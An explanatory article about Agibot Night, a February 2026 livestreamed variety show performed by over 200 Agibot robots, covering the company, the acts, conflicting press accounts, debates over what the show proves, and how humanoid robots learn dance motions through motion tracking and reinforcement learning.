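# Agibot Night: the February 2026 gala performed by more than 200 robots

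## The show and the company behind it

Agibot Night was a variety show with robots as its main performers. Agibot, a robot maker in Shanghai, streamed it at 8 p.m. on Sunday 8 February 2026, nine days before the Lunar New Year. It ran for about an hour. More than 200 robots took part, most of them Agibot's own products. They danced, performed martial arts routines, did magic tricks, lip-synced ballads and acted in comedy sketches. Reuters reported an estimated 1.4 million viewers on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The Chinese title, 机器人奇妙夜, appears in English as "Robot Wonder Night", "Robot Wonderful Night" and "The Magical Night of Robots". Five days after the show, Agibot released a video of a new robot, the Expedition A3, doing kung fu kicks.

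The performers were mostly humanoid robots, which have a head, a torso and two arms, and move on legs or, like many factory models, on a wheeled base. Agibot calls its field "embodied intelligence", the common Chinese term for embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts through a physical body. It must keep a heavy machine upright while it moves, so a routine that would look ordinary from human dancers drew press coverage as far away as Germany when robots performed it.

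Douyin was one of many outlets that carried the show. Reuters also listed the social media platforms RedNote, Sina Weibo and TikTok, and two Chinese-language television networks, HTTV and iCiTi TV. Asia Business Daily's *Robots Throw Kicks in Martial Arts* listed Agibot's own platforms and three media outlets (Xinhua, Global Times and Phoenix Satellite TV). Dao Insights' *AGIBOT launch 'world's first large-scale, all-robot variety show'* listed the Chinese video services Mango TV and Bilibili, and the personal channel of Peng Zhihui, one of Agibot's founders.

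The figure of 1.4 million therefore covers only part of the audience, and Agibot had no immediate estimate for the total. Reuters did not report who made the Douyin estimate or what it counted. It could be everyone who opened the stream, even for a few seconds, or the number watching at the busiest moment, and the two can differ greatly on a livestreaming app.

### Agibot and its robots

Deng Taihua and Peng Zhihui, both former employees of the Chinese technology company Huawei, founded Agibot in 2023, according to Reuters' *Chinese robot maker AgiBot plans Hong Kong IPO next year sources say*. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Launches Hong Kong IPO Process* dates the founding to February and places it in Lingang, an area of Shanghai. Deng, who had led Huawei's computing products division, became Agibot's chairman and chief executive. Peng, its president and chief technology officer, was already a celebrity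 in Chinese technology circles, with an online following under the name 稚晖君 (Zhihuijun). Tencent, the Chinese internet group, and others invested in the company in 2025.

Agibot's Chinese name is Zhiyuan, and some English-language stories call the company "Zhiyuan Robotics". The English name alludes to AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that could do most of what people can do. In a press release for the CES trade fair in Las Vegas, Agibot (2026) said it aimed to build robots for "the AGI era".

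Agibot had only six prototypes in 2023. It built its 1,000th robot in 2025 and its 5,000th on 8 December that year, according to Qiao, in *AgiBot's 5,000th Robot Rolls Off Production Line*. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reports that the total reached 10,000 in March 2026 and 15,000 in June. The show fell between the 5,000th and the 10,000th, when Agibot was building more than 40 robots a day on average, so 200 robots were less than a week's output. Gathering that many would have been a large undertaking for most robotics firms (Qiao found that most Chinese ones had made between 500 and 1,000 in all), but for Agibot, supply was unlikely to be the difficulty.

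Agibot says it has shipped more than 5,100 robots, but accounts differ on whether that figure covers only 2025 or all shipments up to the end of that year. Xu's *AgiBot shipments top 5,100 in 2025*, citing Zhu Jie, the company's director of government affairs, gives it for 2025 alone, while Gasgoo's *Xiaozhi Weekly* gives it as the running total. Hoai Anh's *World's largest humanoid robot maker hosts gala performed entirely by robots* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia counted 5,168 units for 2025, more than for any other maker of humanoid robots. The two accounts of Agibot's figure cannot differ by much, because the company had built only 5,000 robots in total by early December 2025. If it shipped more than 5,100 that year, it can have shipped hardly any in earlier years.

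In announcing the 5,000th robot, Agibot (2025) named eight fields in which customers use its machines:

- guided reception and exhibition services
- entertainment and commercial performances
- manufacturing
- logistics sorting
- security inspection
- commercial cleaning
- collecting data and training
- research and education

Peng told the business news service Yicai that entertainment performances and guided tours remained the most widespread uses of the robots. A variety show was therefore closer to what many customers already did with them than to the factory work the company emphasizes when describing itself.

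Four product lines appeared on stage.

| Line | Form | What Agibot sells it for | Built by 8 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | Full-size humanoid | Presentations, guiding visitors in showrooms | 1,742 (whole A series) |
| X2 | Humanoid of about half size | Entertainment, research, education | 1,846 (whole X series) |
| G2 | Industrial humanoid with force-controlled arms | Factories and logistics | 1,412 (whole G series) |
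| D1 | Four-legged robot | Inspection in difficult terrain and sites | Outside the count |

The three humanoid series add up to exactly 5,000, so Agibot's milestone leaves out the D1. "Force-controlled" means that the arm regulates how hard it pushes as well as where it goes, which helps it fit parts together without breaking them. On stage, the product lines partly kept to their intended uses. The A2 presented and dealt with people, and the X2 did much of the entertaining, according to *Agibot Night*, a report by the German technology news site heise. The G2 and the D1 were further from their intended uses, since both appeared in dance numbers.

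### The programme

The press accounts describe the opening dance in the most detail. Twenty-four X2 robots danced in formation while one hung from wires and manoeuvred through the air, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot firms launch consumer push with entertainment ventures* (2026). Xinhua called the synchronisation flawless. Gasgoo's *World's First Robot Gala Makes Its Debut* went further and credited the robots with "zero deviation in movement". Neither outlet gave a measurement. Every machine strays from its intended path by some amount, so the phrase can only mean that a viewer noticed nothing out of place.

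Asia Business Daily judged that a human dancer would have struggled with the flight on wires, and that the robot stayed stable throughout. The flight was probably the most striking image of the evening. It may have been easier than it looked, because the wires carried the robot's weight and spared it from having to keep its balance, the hardest part of a dance for a robot.

In the martial arts act, *Wulin Assembly*, dozens of robots performed traditional Chinese routines. (The *wulin* is the world of fighters in Chinese martial arts fiction.) Gasgoo singled out balance and planning movement paths as the demanding parts, which is reasonable, since a kick puts the whole weight on one foot while the other leg swings and pulls the body off centre. Hoai Anh also lists boxing among the things the robots did. In its press release on the show, Agibot (2026) named flips and rapid turns among the difficult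 movements but did not say which acts included them.

The gala's comedy included a talk show with several robots, which Xinhua reported got laughs by acting out embarrassment and confusion with their bodies. Xinhua saw this as "nascent emotional intelligence", but a script and a good animator could produce such well-timed gestures, and nothing in its description requires another explanation. The comedy also included a short play in which robots exchanged lines with human actors and moved along with them.

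Human magicians and robots performed card magic together, and Xinhua called a celebrity actor's appearance alongside the robots the most talked-about segment of the night. Only robots performed the floating illusion, in which a robot magician made another robot hover, as in the old "floating lady" trick. Gasgoo must have meant this act when it wrote of the world's first magic show performed entirely by robots, since humans took part in the card tricks. The illusion suits a robot cast because the floating assistant has very little to do and the effect depends on stagecraft.

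The robots lip-synced and gestured to recorded songs. One of the singers seems to have come from another company, AheadForm. Hoai Anh describes a number by Elf Xuan, a robot AheadForm developed that has very lifelike facial expressions. Agibot did not mention AheadForm in its release.

In the fashion show, robots walked down a runway, which put their ordinary walk on display with little else to look at. The walk was worth showing off because Chinese humanoids had moved with what Xinhua called a doddering "grandma gait" until about a year before.

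People danced with the robots in at least two numbers. One was a waltz with a human partner. In another, human dancers performed group routines with G2 humanoids and D1 quadrupeds. Agibot presented these routines as a demonstration of "real-time alignment between human movement and robotic motion", but on screen, a robot following a dancer looks much the same as a trained dancer matching a robot that repeats a fixed routine.

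Asia Business Daily mentions two smaller items, a panda robot that appeared with children and a sign-language robot for deaf viewers. It is unclear whether the sign-language robot interpreted speech live or reproduced prepared signs. Robots also introduced the acts. According to Gizmochina, a technology news site, the full-size humanoids did this.

In some segments, Agibot's robots appeared alongside what the company called well-known consumer and lifestyle brands. Agibot did not name the brands in its release or disclose whether they had paid. It said the segments demonstrated that humanoid robots can fit into commercial settings. The segments also resemble sponsorship, a familiar part of Chinese television galas.

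### Where the accounts disagree

Much of the coverage drew on Agibot's announcement and footage, and small changes of wording produced some large differences of fact.

Reports differ slightly on the number of acts. heise counted ten and Dao Insights twelve, while Agibot's release gave no number. Both articles contain dating errors that make them less reliable: heise wrongly dated the show to a Monday, and Dao Insights placed it a few days after the state broadcaster's New Year gala, when it took place eight days before. The brand segments and the sign-language item could each be counted as separate acts or as parts of others, which is enough to explain the difference.

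The total of more than 200 robots includes some that served as audience members. Before the show, Agibot had promised an "all-robot" format in which, according to Gasgoo, more than 200 units would "take center stage" and handle both the performance and the interaction with the audience. Reuters reported that the show employed over 200 robots and that some Agibot humanoids waved from an audience section. Agibot later explained in Asia Business Daily that the 200 worked as actors, narrators and members of the audience. The company did not publish a breakdown, and the only exact number for any act is 24, for the opening dance, with "dozens" for the martial arts. Sitting and waving poses few of the balance and timing problems that a robot faces in the middle of a formation.

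Not all of the robots were humanoids, although Xinhua wrote of "over 200 humanoid robots". The D1 has four legs and is not a humanoid in the ordinary sense, but Agibot listed it under its "full-spectrum humanoid robotics portfolio". The evidence supports only a count of more than 200 robots, most of them humanoid.

People also appeared on stage, contrary to some reports. Gizmochina described the robots as the sole performers on stage, and Hoai Anh wrote that robots made up the whole cast and the whole audience, but both articles later mention human dancers. Agibot's own release mentions human dancers and magicians, and Asia Business Daily adds actors and children. The error probably began with the company's slogans. Advance publicity called the format "all-robot", and on the day Agibot spoke of an event "fully led by humanoid robots", which is easily misread as meaning that no people took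 part. The wording in CGTN's *Chinese robotics firm unveils world-first humanoid machines at gala event* (2026), "almost entirely by humanoid robots", is more accurate.

It is harder to establish whether the robots performed live. Agibot called the show a live event, Reuters reported that the company live-streamed it, and Xinhua called it a live gala. These descriptions establish that the programme went out at a set hour, but not that the robots were on stage at that hour, because a company can livestream a finished recording. The difference affects how much the show proves about the robots' abilities, since a recording allows second takes and an editor can remove a fall.

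Gizmochina reported that the robots operated continuously for 60 minutes without resets or breaks. That would be a good result if the same machines worked for the whole hour, but with more than 200 robots and ten or twelve acts, most may have worked for only a few minutes each, and a failure off camera would not have interrupted the show. There are also few independent witnesses. Reuters filed its story from Beijing, and heise, Gasgoo and Hoai Anh all used pictures or video from Agibot. It is safest to say only that Agibot streamed the show on 8 February and described the performance as live.

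### The New Year season and the state gala

Agibot timed its show around the Spring Festival Gala, the variety show that the state broadcaster CCTV airs every Lunar New Year's Eve. The gala first ran in 1983, and Guinness World Records lists it as the world's most-watched annual television programme, according to the South China Morning Post. It lasts about five hours and mixes songs, dances, comedy and opera with political messages. Agibot Night borrowed this format, including the comedy sketches, but was a separate event from the CCTV gala.

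Robots became a main attraction of the state gala in January 2025. In "Yangge Bot", a segment staged by the film director Zhang Yimou, 16 humanoids from Unitree Robotics danced the *yangge*, a folk dance, with dancers from Xinjiang Arts University. Unitree, based in Hangzhou, is one of Agibot's chief rivals. Less than three weeks later, its founder was invited to a high-profile symposium chaired by President Xi Jinping, and the company later prepared a stock market listing. The gala did not necessarily lead to either, since Unitree was already prominent. Still, other robot makers could see how valuable an appearance might be, and Reuters described the gala as an important, if unlikely, venue for the industry.

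Four humanoid robot companies took part in CCTV's Spring Festival gala on 16 February 2026: Unitree, Galbot, Noetix and MagicLab. Their robots danced, appeared in comedy sketches and featured in a short film, according to Caixin Global (2026). Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) describes how Unitree's robots moved on from rather stiff dancing in 2025 to a martial arts number. The gala had reached 677 million viewers across platforms by midnight, according to *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (Chen, 2026). That is more than 480 times Agibot's estimated audience on Douyin. The comparison is tilted in CCTV's favour because its figure covers all platforms and Agibot's covers a single app, but no plausible correction would bring the two close.

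A few days before Agibot Night, the internet company NetEase and its music service released their own 15-minute New Year gala. It featured songs and animation made with generative AI, and no robots.

Agibot had announced that it would not be at the CCTV gala. Securities Times, a state-run newspaper, reported that the company wanted to concentrate its spending on research and development. Agibot did not respond when Reuters asked about this. Gasgoo reported that the company itself had given the same reason, citing budget constraints. Agibot denied a rumour that it had opened the bidding for a place at the gala at 60 million yuan and that Unitree had raised it to 100 million.

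The reported price may be accurate even if there was no auction. Caixin Global's summary of its own story reports that each of the four companies spent over 100 million yuan, about 14.5 million dollars. The summary also misdates the gala to 2024, so the figure should be treated with some caution. A price that high would make the budget explanation believable. Deng had put Agibot's revenue in the tens of millions of yuan for 2024 and said it could exceed 1 billion in 2025. A place at the gala would have cost around a tenth of the revenue he thought possible for 2025, and more than the company's entire revenue for 2024.

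The explanation leaves out that Agibot then paid for an hour-long show of its own. The show's cost is unknown, but it may have been far below 100 million yuan because Agibot made the robots itself. The company could also recover some of the money, as it announced that theatres, performance centres and science museums already intended to buy the rights to the programme and stage it regularly. If Agibot Night was much cheaper than the CCTV gala, Agibot could have saved money by skipping the gala and spent some of it on its own show. But that is harder to reconcile with the idea that the company wanted its money for research and had no interest in publicity.

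Agibot also had less need than its rivals for what the state gala seemed to offer, because it had already demonstrated two of its robots to Xi during a visit in April 2025. Reuters reported that the company gained prominence after this inspection.

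## Three readings of the show

Agibot presented the show as a test of its robots, Reuters called it a promotional stunt, and Dao Insights saw it as the start of an entertainment business. There is a serious argument for each view, but few of the people who made these arguments were discussing Agibot Night. Most of the named experts commented on the CCTV gala eight days later, where only robots from Agibot's rivals appeared, or on humanoid robots in general. Their points apply to Agibot's show to the extent that the two events were alike. At both, robots performed planned acts on a prepared stage.

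### A test of the technology

Qiu Heng, Agibot's chief marketing officer, argued in the company's press release that the show was "a real-world test of stability, consistency, and system-level coordination", because many robots had to keep up demanding performances at the same time. Qiu did not define these terms. Stability presumably means that a robot stays on its feet and its software keeps running. Consistency would mean that a robot performs a routine the same way each time, and that two dozen machines of one model perform it alike. Coordination would mean that each robot in the group starts on the beat and keeps to its own patch of floor.

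Agibot based its case on the number of robots and their steadiness. It argued that their reliability on stage reflected its "growing commercial maturity" in manufacturing and deployment, and that humanoid robots were moving beyond limited trials. It did not claim that any single movement was a breakthrough, and heise noted that the company had not tried for athletic records. CCTV, by contrast, advertised a list of firsts for its own gala. *China showcases humanoid martial arts robots* (Min, 2026) mentions vaulting over tables, an aerial flip and a spin of seven and a half turns.

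Some outsiders agreed. Fox News wrote that the evening felt like pure entertainment but functioned as "a high pressure systems test playing out in public". A speaker quoted in Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Chinese magazine, made the same case more forcefully about the CCTV gala. The speaker said that kung fu in formation was not an empty display, because it requires whole-body control, balance during fast movement and coordination between machines. The speaker added that finishing such a programme under great pressure, with no tolerance for error, was a large-scale public test of reliability.

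An hour-long live show also avoids a known weakness of promotional videos, which is that cuts can keep viewers from seeing a whole task. In NYU's *Elon Musk's humanoid robot*, the university's roboticist Ludovic Righetti discussed a video of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid. Apart from a slow walk on flat ground, every sequence lasted two or three seconds before the point of view changed. Righetti said that when no single shot captures a whole task, the robot is usually not doing it well. Roboticists require uncut footage in scientific papers.

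In full, the argument for the show as a test runs like this:

1. A company can film a short routine many times and publish the one attempt that worked.
2. In a live show it gets one attempt at each act, and every additional robot is another chance for something to go wrong in front of the audience.
3. Agibot's robots got through an hour of acts, some of them in large groups, without an obvious failure.
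4. The robots and the software that coordinates them must therefore be reliable, at least for routines of this kind.

The point about numbers has some merit. If each of the 24 robots in the opening formation had a 1% chance of falling, independently of the others, at least one would fall in about one performance out of five (1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.21). A clean dance at the first attempt is therefore mild evidence that each robot's risk was low. The evidence is much weaker if Agibot recorded the dance beforehand, which remains possible. Even in a live broadcast, the director can hide a mistake by switching to another camera.

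Engineers would also expect a test to have a pass mark and a published result. Agibot's release gives no pass mark, no result, and no count of falls, repairs or replaced robots. Outsiders can check only that the programme reached its end and that reviewers noticed nothing badly wrong.

### A promotion

Reuters used the phrase "promotional stunt" to describe the show's purpose. It observed that Chinese manufacturers were pitching their robots' song-and-dance skills to potential customers, investors and government officials as well as the general public. Agibot had reasons to court all of them. It was planning to sell shares in Hong Kong, and it had seen Unitree's founder invited to meet Xi within weeks of a televised dance. heise thought Agibot probably also wanted the visibility to sell more robots to industry.

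Agibot was also openly competing with Unitree for first place. According to the cnyes article *智元,想跟宇樹爭第一*, Unitree rushed out a statement in January 2026 disputing a ranking that put Agibot ahead of it in 2025 shipments. A month later, the two companies were competing for attention over the same holiday, Unitree on state television and Agibot with its own gala.

Reuters compared the show with a 2024 event where Elon Musk promoted Optimus by having the robots tend bar under human direction. The comparison is unflattering, but Reuters did not report that people were directing Agibot's robots.

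A company can advertise a good product by demonstrating it, so the show's promotional purpose does not settle what the robots can do. Sceptics must also argue that a stage performance is poor evidence of useful ability. Several people argued this about the CCTV gala. Hans Liwång, a professor of systems science for defence and security at the Swedish Defence University, told Min that a "rehearsed, preplanned, and controlled show" reveals little about the state of the technology and probably overstates it. Hong Liu of Fudan University in Shanghai made a narrower criticism in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?* Liu (2026) called the stage a controlled environment and saw a remaining gap in the robots' ability to generalize, or cope with situations unlike those they have practised.

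A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2026) made a similar point, citing Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, whose robots starred in the CCTV gala. Wang said that homes differ too much for a single "brain" to cope easily with all of them. He expected robots to be used sooner in more fixed settings, such as factories and guided tours.

Applied to Agibot Night, the sceptics' argument comes to this:

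1. Agibot chose the acts and the stage, and it could rehearse until the routines worked.
2. A robot that repeats a planned routine does not have to recognize unfamiliar objects or recover from events that nobody foresaw.
3. Useful work in homes and in many workplaces demands both.
4. A successful show is therefore weak evidence of usefulness, although the company gains if viewers take it for strong evidence.

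This argument is persuasive about usefulness, but Liwång's broader statement, that such a show tells us little about the technology at all, goes too far. Min describes the robots at CCTV's 2025 gala as performing a wobbly folk dance and those of 2026 as notably more stable. Both years' robots had rehearsed for a controlled stage, so staging alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Liu credits the robots with progressing from being able to move to moving stably, with better closed-loop control (a robot's use of its own sensor readings to correct a movement while making it). Fidelity's *What kung fu robots tell us about China's humanoid revolution*, an investment firm's view of the CCTV performance, likewise describes dramatic progress within a year, with the bigger challenge of usefulness still ahead. Agibot Night had no earlier edition, so its progress is harder to judge.

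Marina Zhang (2026), also writing about the CCTV gala, rejected the word "stunt" and called the show "an industrial signal" of China's attempt to move the AI race from software in the cloud to machines in the physical economy. She pointed to German chancellor Friedrich Merz's visit to Unitree a few days later. The visit is good evidence that governments take the industry seriously, but not that the robots can work.

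### Doubts about the whole field

Other critics, writing about humanoid robots in general rather than galas, doubt that the machines will soon be useful. If they are right, a polished performance should not change anyone's mind. Gordon (2025), in *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, reported experts' view that robots still struggle with simple human movements. One reason, according to Caixin Global, is that a shortage of training data on handling real objects limits what robots can do outside demonstrations.

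Rodney Brooks has made the most detailed case. He led a robotics group at MIT and founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of humanoid robots for factories. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* appeared in September 2025, five months before Agibot Night, and criticizes Tesla and the American firm Figure by name, but not Agibot. It starts from the industry's own sales argument that a humanoid makes economic sense if it can take over any manual job, which requires hands nearly as capable as a person's. Companies hope to teach robots this dexterity by feeding a learning system large amounts of video of people using their hands.

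Brooks accepts that learning from large amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, he argues, engineers had first worked out how to put the raw data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech recognition built on decades of work on compressing telephone calls without losing the words. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. To show how much people depend on touch for ordinary tasks, Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Because video records how fingers move but not what they feel, Brooks concludes that video alone will not teach dexterity. He expects the first profitable deployment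 of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

In a comment on the essay, one reader objected that a machine might learn the same tasks from other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks replied that he was arguing only against reliance on ordinary cameras. That makes his argument narrower than his forecast, because a company could accept the argument and add better sensors. The ten-year figure comes from his own rule of thumb about how long laboratory results take to reach customers. Brooks also has a commercial interest. His current company builds wheeled robots for warehouses, and investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are coming.

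The dancing, walking and kung fu at Agibot Night hardly test a robot's hands. The most likely exception is the card magic, but human magicians took part in those tricks.

Brooks also makes a safety argument that fits Agibot's choice of robots fairly well. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has about eight times the mass (2³) and, by his estimate, needs eight times the energy to keep its balance. If it falls, its legs can hit a bystander with great force. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot and considers half-size ones much less dangerous. The half-size X2 did much of the dancing at Agibot Night. The G2 humanoids that danced in a group with people are wheeled robots, according to Xinmin Weekly, and the D1 has four legs. People dancing among these machines does not refute Brooks's warning about full-size walking robots. The waltz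 would be better evidence against it if the human's partner was a full-size robot on legs.

Officials had doubts too. On 27 November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's chief economic planning agency, warned about the industry. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said humanoid robots had yet to mature fully in their technology, business models and uses, according to Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025). China had more than 150 companies making them, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Li feared a glut of near-identical products and less room for research. She spoke of balancing "the speed of growth against the risk of bubbles", according to Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025).

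Li's quoted remarks were about the sector and did not mention Agibot. Bloomberg itself, in the story that Fortune carried, named Agibot among the start-ups whose robots had spread across social media. The story dated the investment boom to Unitree's dance at the 2025 gala. Li's warning gives the promotional view some indirect support, because in a market with 150 makers of similar robots, a company gains a great deal from being remembered. Investors have also been willing to put money in long before the technology is ready. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Unitree's shares had risen 460% on its stock market listing, while Wang put the robots' "ChatGPT moment" years away.

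### A product in its own right

Dao Insights reported that Agibot intended the show as a "long-term IP", with plans for touring and commercial licensing. (IP, short for intellectual property, here means a title that its owner can sell again and again.) Dao Insights concluded that robotics was turning from an industrial capability into a cultural product. The reasoning is simple:

1. People will pay for entertainment that they enjoy.
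2. Their enjoyment does not depend on whether a robot could also sort parcels, or on whether it understands its own jokes.
3. Agibot has the robots and the finished routines, so it can stage the show again for less than the first performance cost.
4. The show can therefore make money even if the robots never learn to do anything else.

Most of the sceptics' objections do little to weaken this argument, because theatre audiences accept wires, scripts and puppeteers. If Agibot's staff had steered a robot by remote control, that would undermine Qiu's claim about testing the technology, but a sketch could be just as funny. Ma Hongyun, a photographer and writer with 4.8 million followers on Weibo, wrote of robots that "begin to have a sense of humour" in a post that Reuters quoted. The post is fairly good evidence that the comedy worked on at least one viewer, though it is poor evidence about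 what goes on inside a robot.

Bookings since then suggest that venues want such robots. More than 300 Agibot machines entered regular service at a Chimelong theme park in southern China on 24 September, according to Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026). Abroad, a robot dance act won four yeses from a talent-show panel that included the actress Sofía Vergara. The World of Chinese (2026) described the act but added that such performances are far less novel to Chinese viewers. A business that depends on surprise may therefore lose its audience in China first.

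Agibot's leaders do not present entertainment as their goal. When asked about Unitree in April 2026, Peng Zhihui said Agibot wanted to put its robots to use in real settings and bring customers actual productivity, cnyes reported. Yao Maoqing, a senior vice-president, told Xinmin Weekly that once humanoids enter ordinary homes, the industry will be worth the number of mobile phones multiplied by the price of a car. Entertainment alone could not support that valuation. An early-stage investor, whom cnyes did not name, warned that the value investors place on future uses could fall to zero if the industry did not make its robots more versatile and find real demand in 2026. Even a successful tour might disappoint shareholders who had invested in the expectation of a general-purpose worker.

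### Where the readings conflict

Agibot Night could have been a test, a promotion and a product at once. Agibot has since staged an event that was plainly more than one of these. In October 2026, 110 of its Expedition A3 robots set a Guinness record for the most humanoid robots dancing simultaneously, which was good publicity. According to Global Times' *110 humanoid robots set Guinness world record for synchronized dancing in China* (2026), Agibot also described the attempt as a test of coordination and positioning, and said that the robots would go on to cultural and tourism performances, among other uses.

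The plan to tour even depends on part of Qiu's claim. A touring show needs robots that perform consistently, because a theatre cannot sell tickets if they fall over every night, but the robots do not need to cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

The conflicts come from the stronger versions of each view. If the show was nothing but a stunt, the licensing plans should come to little. If it showed commercial maturity, as Agibot said, then Liwång was wrong to think that rehearsed shows reveal so little. And if the robots need only entertain, Agibot is aiming well below what Peng and Yao have promised. Four questions divide these positions:

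1. How much did the robots do on their own? They may have balanced themselves through fixed routines, responded to their partners or obeyed hidden operators. Much of Qiu's case depends on the answer, and the licensing plan hardly depends on it at all.
2. What do large numbers prove? A clean performance by 200 robots could come from reliable machines, or from long rehearsals, spare robots and easy parts.
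3. Does stage skill carry over to work? Agibot treats steadiness on stage as a sign that its robots are ready for customers. Liu sees a gap between the stage and open settings, and Brooks's argument implies that a dance leaves the hardest problem, the hands, untouched.
4. Does demand last? Theatres and parks may keep booking robots once the novelty has worn off, in which case Agibot Night was the start of a business. If they stop, Reuters' description will have been the accurate one.

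## How much the robots did on their own

Agibot's release on the show describes the acts and the robots but does not explain how the company controlled the robots. It doesn't mention operators or scripts, but it doesn't rule them out either. How much the robots did on their own can therefore only be inferred from what each act demanded and from what humanoid robots elsewhere could do by early 2026. Most likely, people set nearly every movement in advance, and the two-legged robots kept their own balance while performing.

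Engineers can control a performing robot in four main ways, which leave very different amounts to the machine.

- Replay: a computer sends the motors a stored series of joint angles. Nothing in the program checks whether the robot is tipping over.
- Motion tracking: a control policy (a trained program that turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second) follows a reference motion, the recorded or animated movement that the robot has to reproduce. The policy departs from the recording where balance requires it.
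- Teleoperation: a person at a distance directs the robot in real time, for example with a joystick or by wearing sensors that capture the person's own movements.
- Choice of action: software selects what the robot does next from what its cameras and microphones pick up, as when a robot answers an unexpected question.

Replaying a stored list of joint angles is enough for a robot that sits in the audience and waves, or for one on wheels that moves only its arms. It isn't enough for a robot on two legs, which must also react to small slips because they can quickly become falls.

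One robot can combine several of these methods. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) describes a single policy that followed both recorded motions and a live teleoperator. Running on Unitree's G1 humanoid, it performed single-leg squats and side kicks from recordings without extra training. Someone in the audience could hardly tell whether such a robot was following a recording or a hidden operator, since the same policy moves the legs in both cases.

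Balancing is a separate task from deciding what to do, so a robot in the martial arts number may have done all of its own balancing without deciding any of its moves.

### How a robot learns a dance

The motion-tracking method came from computer animation. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) trained simulated characters to copy short clips of human movement, including backflips, cartwheels and spinning kicks. One character was a model of the humanoid robot Atlas, but they used no physical robots. Robotics groups have since applied the method to real robots. They record a movement, adapt it to the robot's body (retargeting), train a controller in simulation, and transfer it to the robot.

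The usual source of recordings is motion capture, in which cameras or body-worn sensors record how a performer's joints move. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2019), in *SFV*, called this "quite a hassle" and taught simulated characters from ordinary video instead. Video is plentiful but gives rougher data. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) lists faults in movements taken from AI-generated clips, including sliding feet, overextended joints and body parts that briefly pass through each other. An animator can also create the movement from scratch, as was done for the dragon that learned to walk in DeepMimic.

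Retargeting converts the human movement into one that the robot's joints and proportions allow. A robot half a person's height has to take shorter steps. The robot also has far fewer degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements, than a dancer. The G1 in *SENTINEL* (2025) has 29. *KungfuBot* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2025) added a step that filtered and corrected the movements so that they obeyed physical constraints as far as possible. Retargeting produces a series of poses but not the forces needed to achieve them, which the policy has to learn by practice.

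The practice takes place in a simulator, through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a numerical reward. DeepMimic's policy issued commands 30 times per simulated second, and at each step the program scored how closely the character matched the clip:

reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × joint speed + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × centre of mass

Each of the four terms has the form exp(−k × squared error), so it equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. A larger k makes the term stricter. Peng and colleagues set k to 2 for pose (the angles of the joints), 0.1 for joint speed, 40 for the positions of the hands and feet in metres, and 10 for the centre of mass. A single hand 10 centimetres out of place cuts the hands-and-feet term to 0.67, and a single hand 30 centimetres out of place cuts it to 0.03.

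A score like this gives little guidance to a character whose movement is far from correct. For example, a character that cannot yet land a backflip scores lower by jumping than by staying put. The DeepMimic team started each attempt at a random moment of the clip, sometimes in mid-air, so that the character could practise the landing before it had mastered the jump. They also ended an attempt as soon as the head or torso hit the ground. The backflip lasts 1.75 seconds and took 72 million samples to learn. At 30 samples a second, that is about 28 days of continuous practice, although simulators can run much faster than real time.

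In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) extended the method to recordings several minutes long. They added penalties for jerky commands, for joints near their limits and for limbs that hit each other. They also made the simulator return more often to the seconds where the robot kept failing. With this last change, the policies learned each of three long sequences in 10,000 rounds of training or fewer. Without it, they were still failing at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balance after 30,000 rounds.

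### From commands to balance

The policy does not set the motors' force directly. It chooses a target angle for each joint, and a simpler and faster controller works out the torque, or twisting force:

torque = kp × (target angle − angle) − kd × joint speed

The first part works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that slows the joint. In *SENTINEL*, the policy sets new targets 50 times a second and the controller updates the torque 200 times a second. For the G1's knee, *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* used Unitree's default values, kp = 300 and kd = 6. If the knee is 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target and moving towards it at 1 radian per second, the torque is 300 × 0.1 − 6 × 1 = 24 newton-metres.

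The formula also explains much of the trouble with replaying recorded motion on legs. The spring pulls only when the knee is away from its target angle, so a motionless knee carrying a load of 30 newton-metres settles 0.1 radians short of the recorded angle. Every loaded joint sags a little in this way, and the robot's whole pose differs slightly from the recorded one. An engineer could correct the recording for the sag, but not for a slippery patch of floor that nobody knew about.

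A trained policy avoids this problem by setting targets that the joint will never reach. Liao and colleagues deliberately kept the joints soft and used the target angles to produce torque. Soft joints also absorb more of the shock of landing.

The last stage is transfer to the physical robot, where agile movements often fail. *ASAP* (2025) attributes this to a mismatch between simulated and real-world physics. Engineers usually respond by varying the simulated physics during training, so that the real robot falls within the range of conditions already practised. In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the coefficient of static friction between 0.3 and 1.6, moved the centre of mass by up to 5 centimetres and delayed commands by up to 15 milliseconds. They also shoved the simulated robot every one to three seconds. Too much variation can make a policy stiff and cautious. Liao's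 group varied only friction, the torso's centre of mass and small errors in joint calibration, along with some shoving, and thought this restraint was one reason for their good results.

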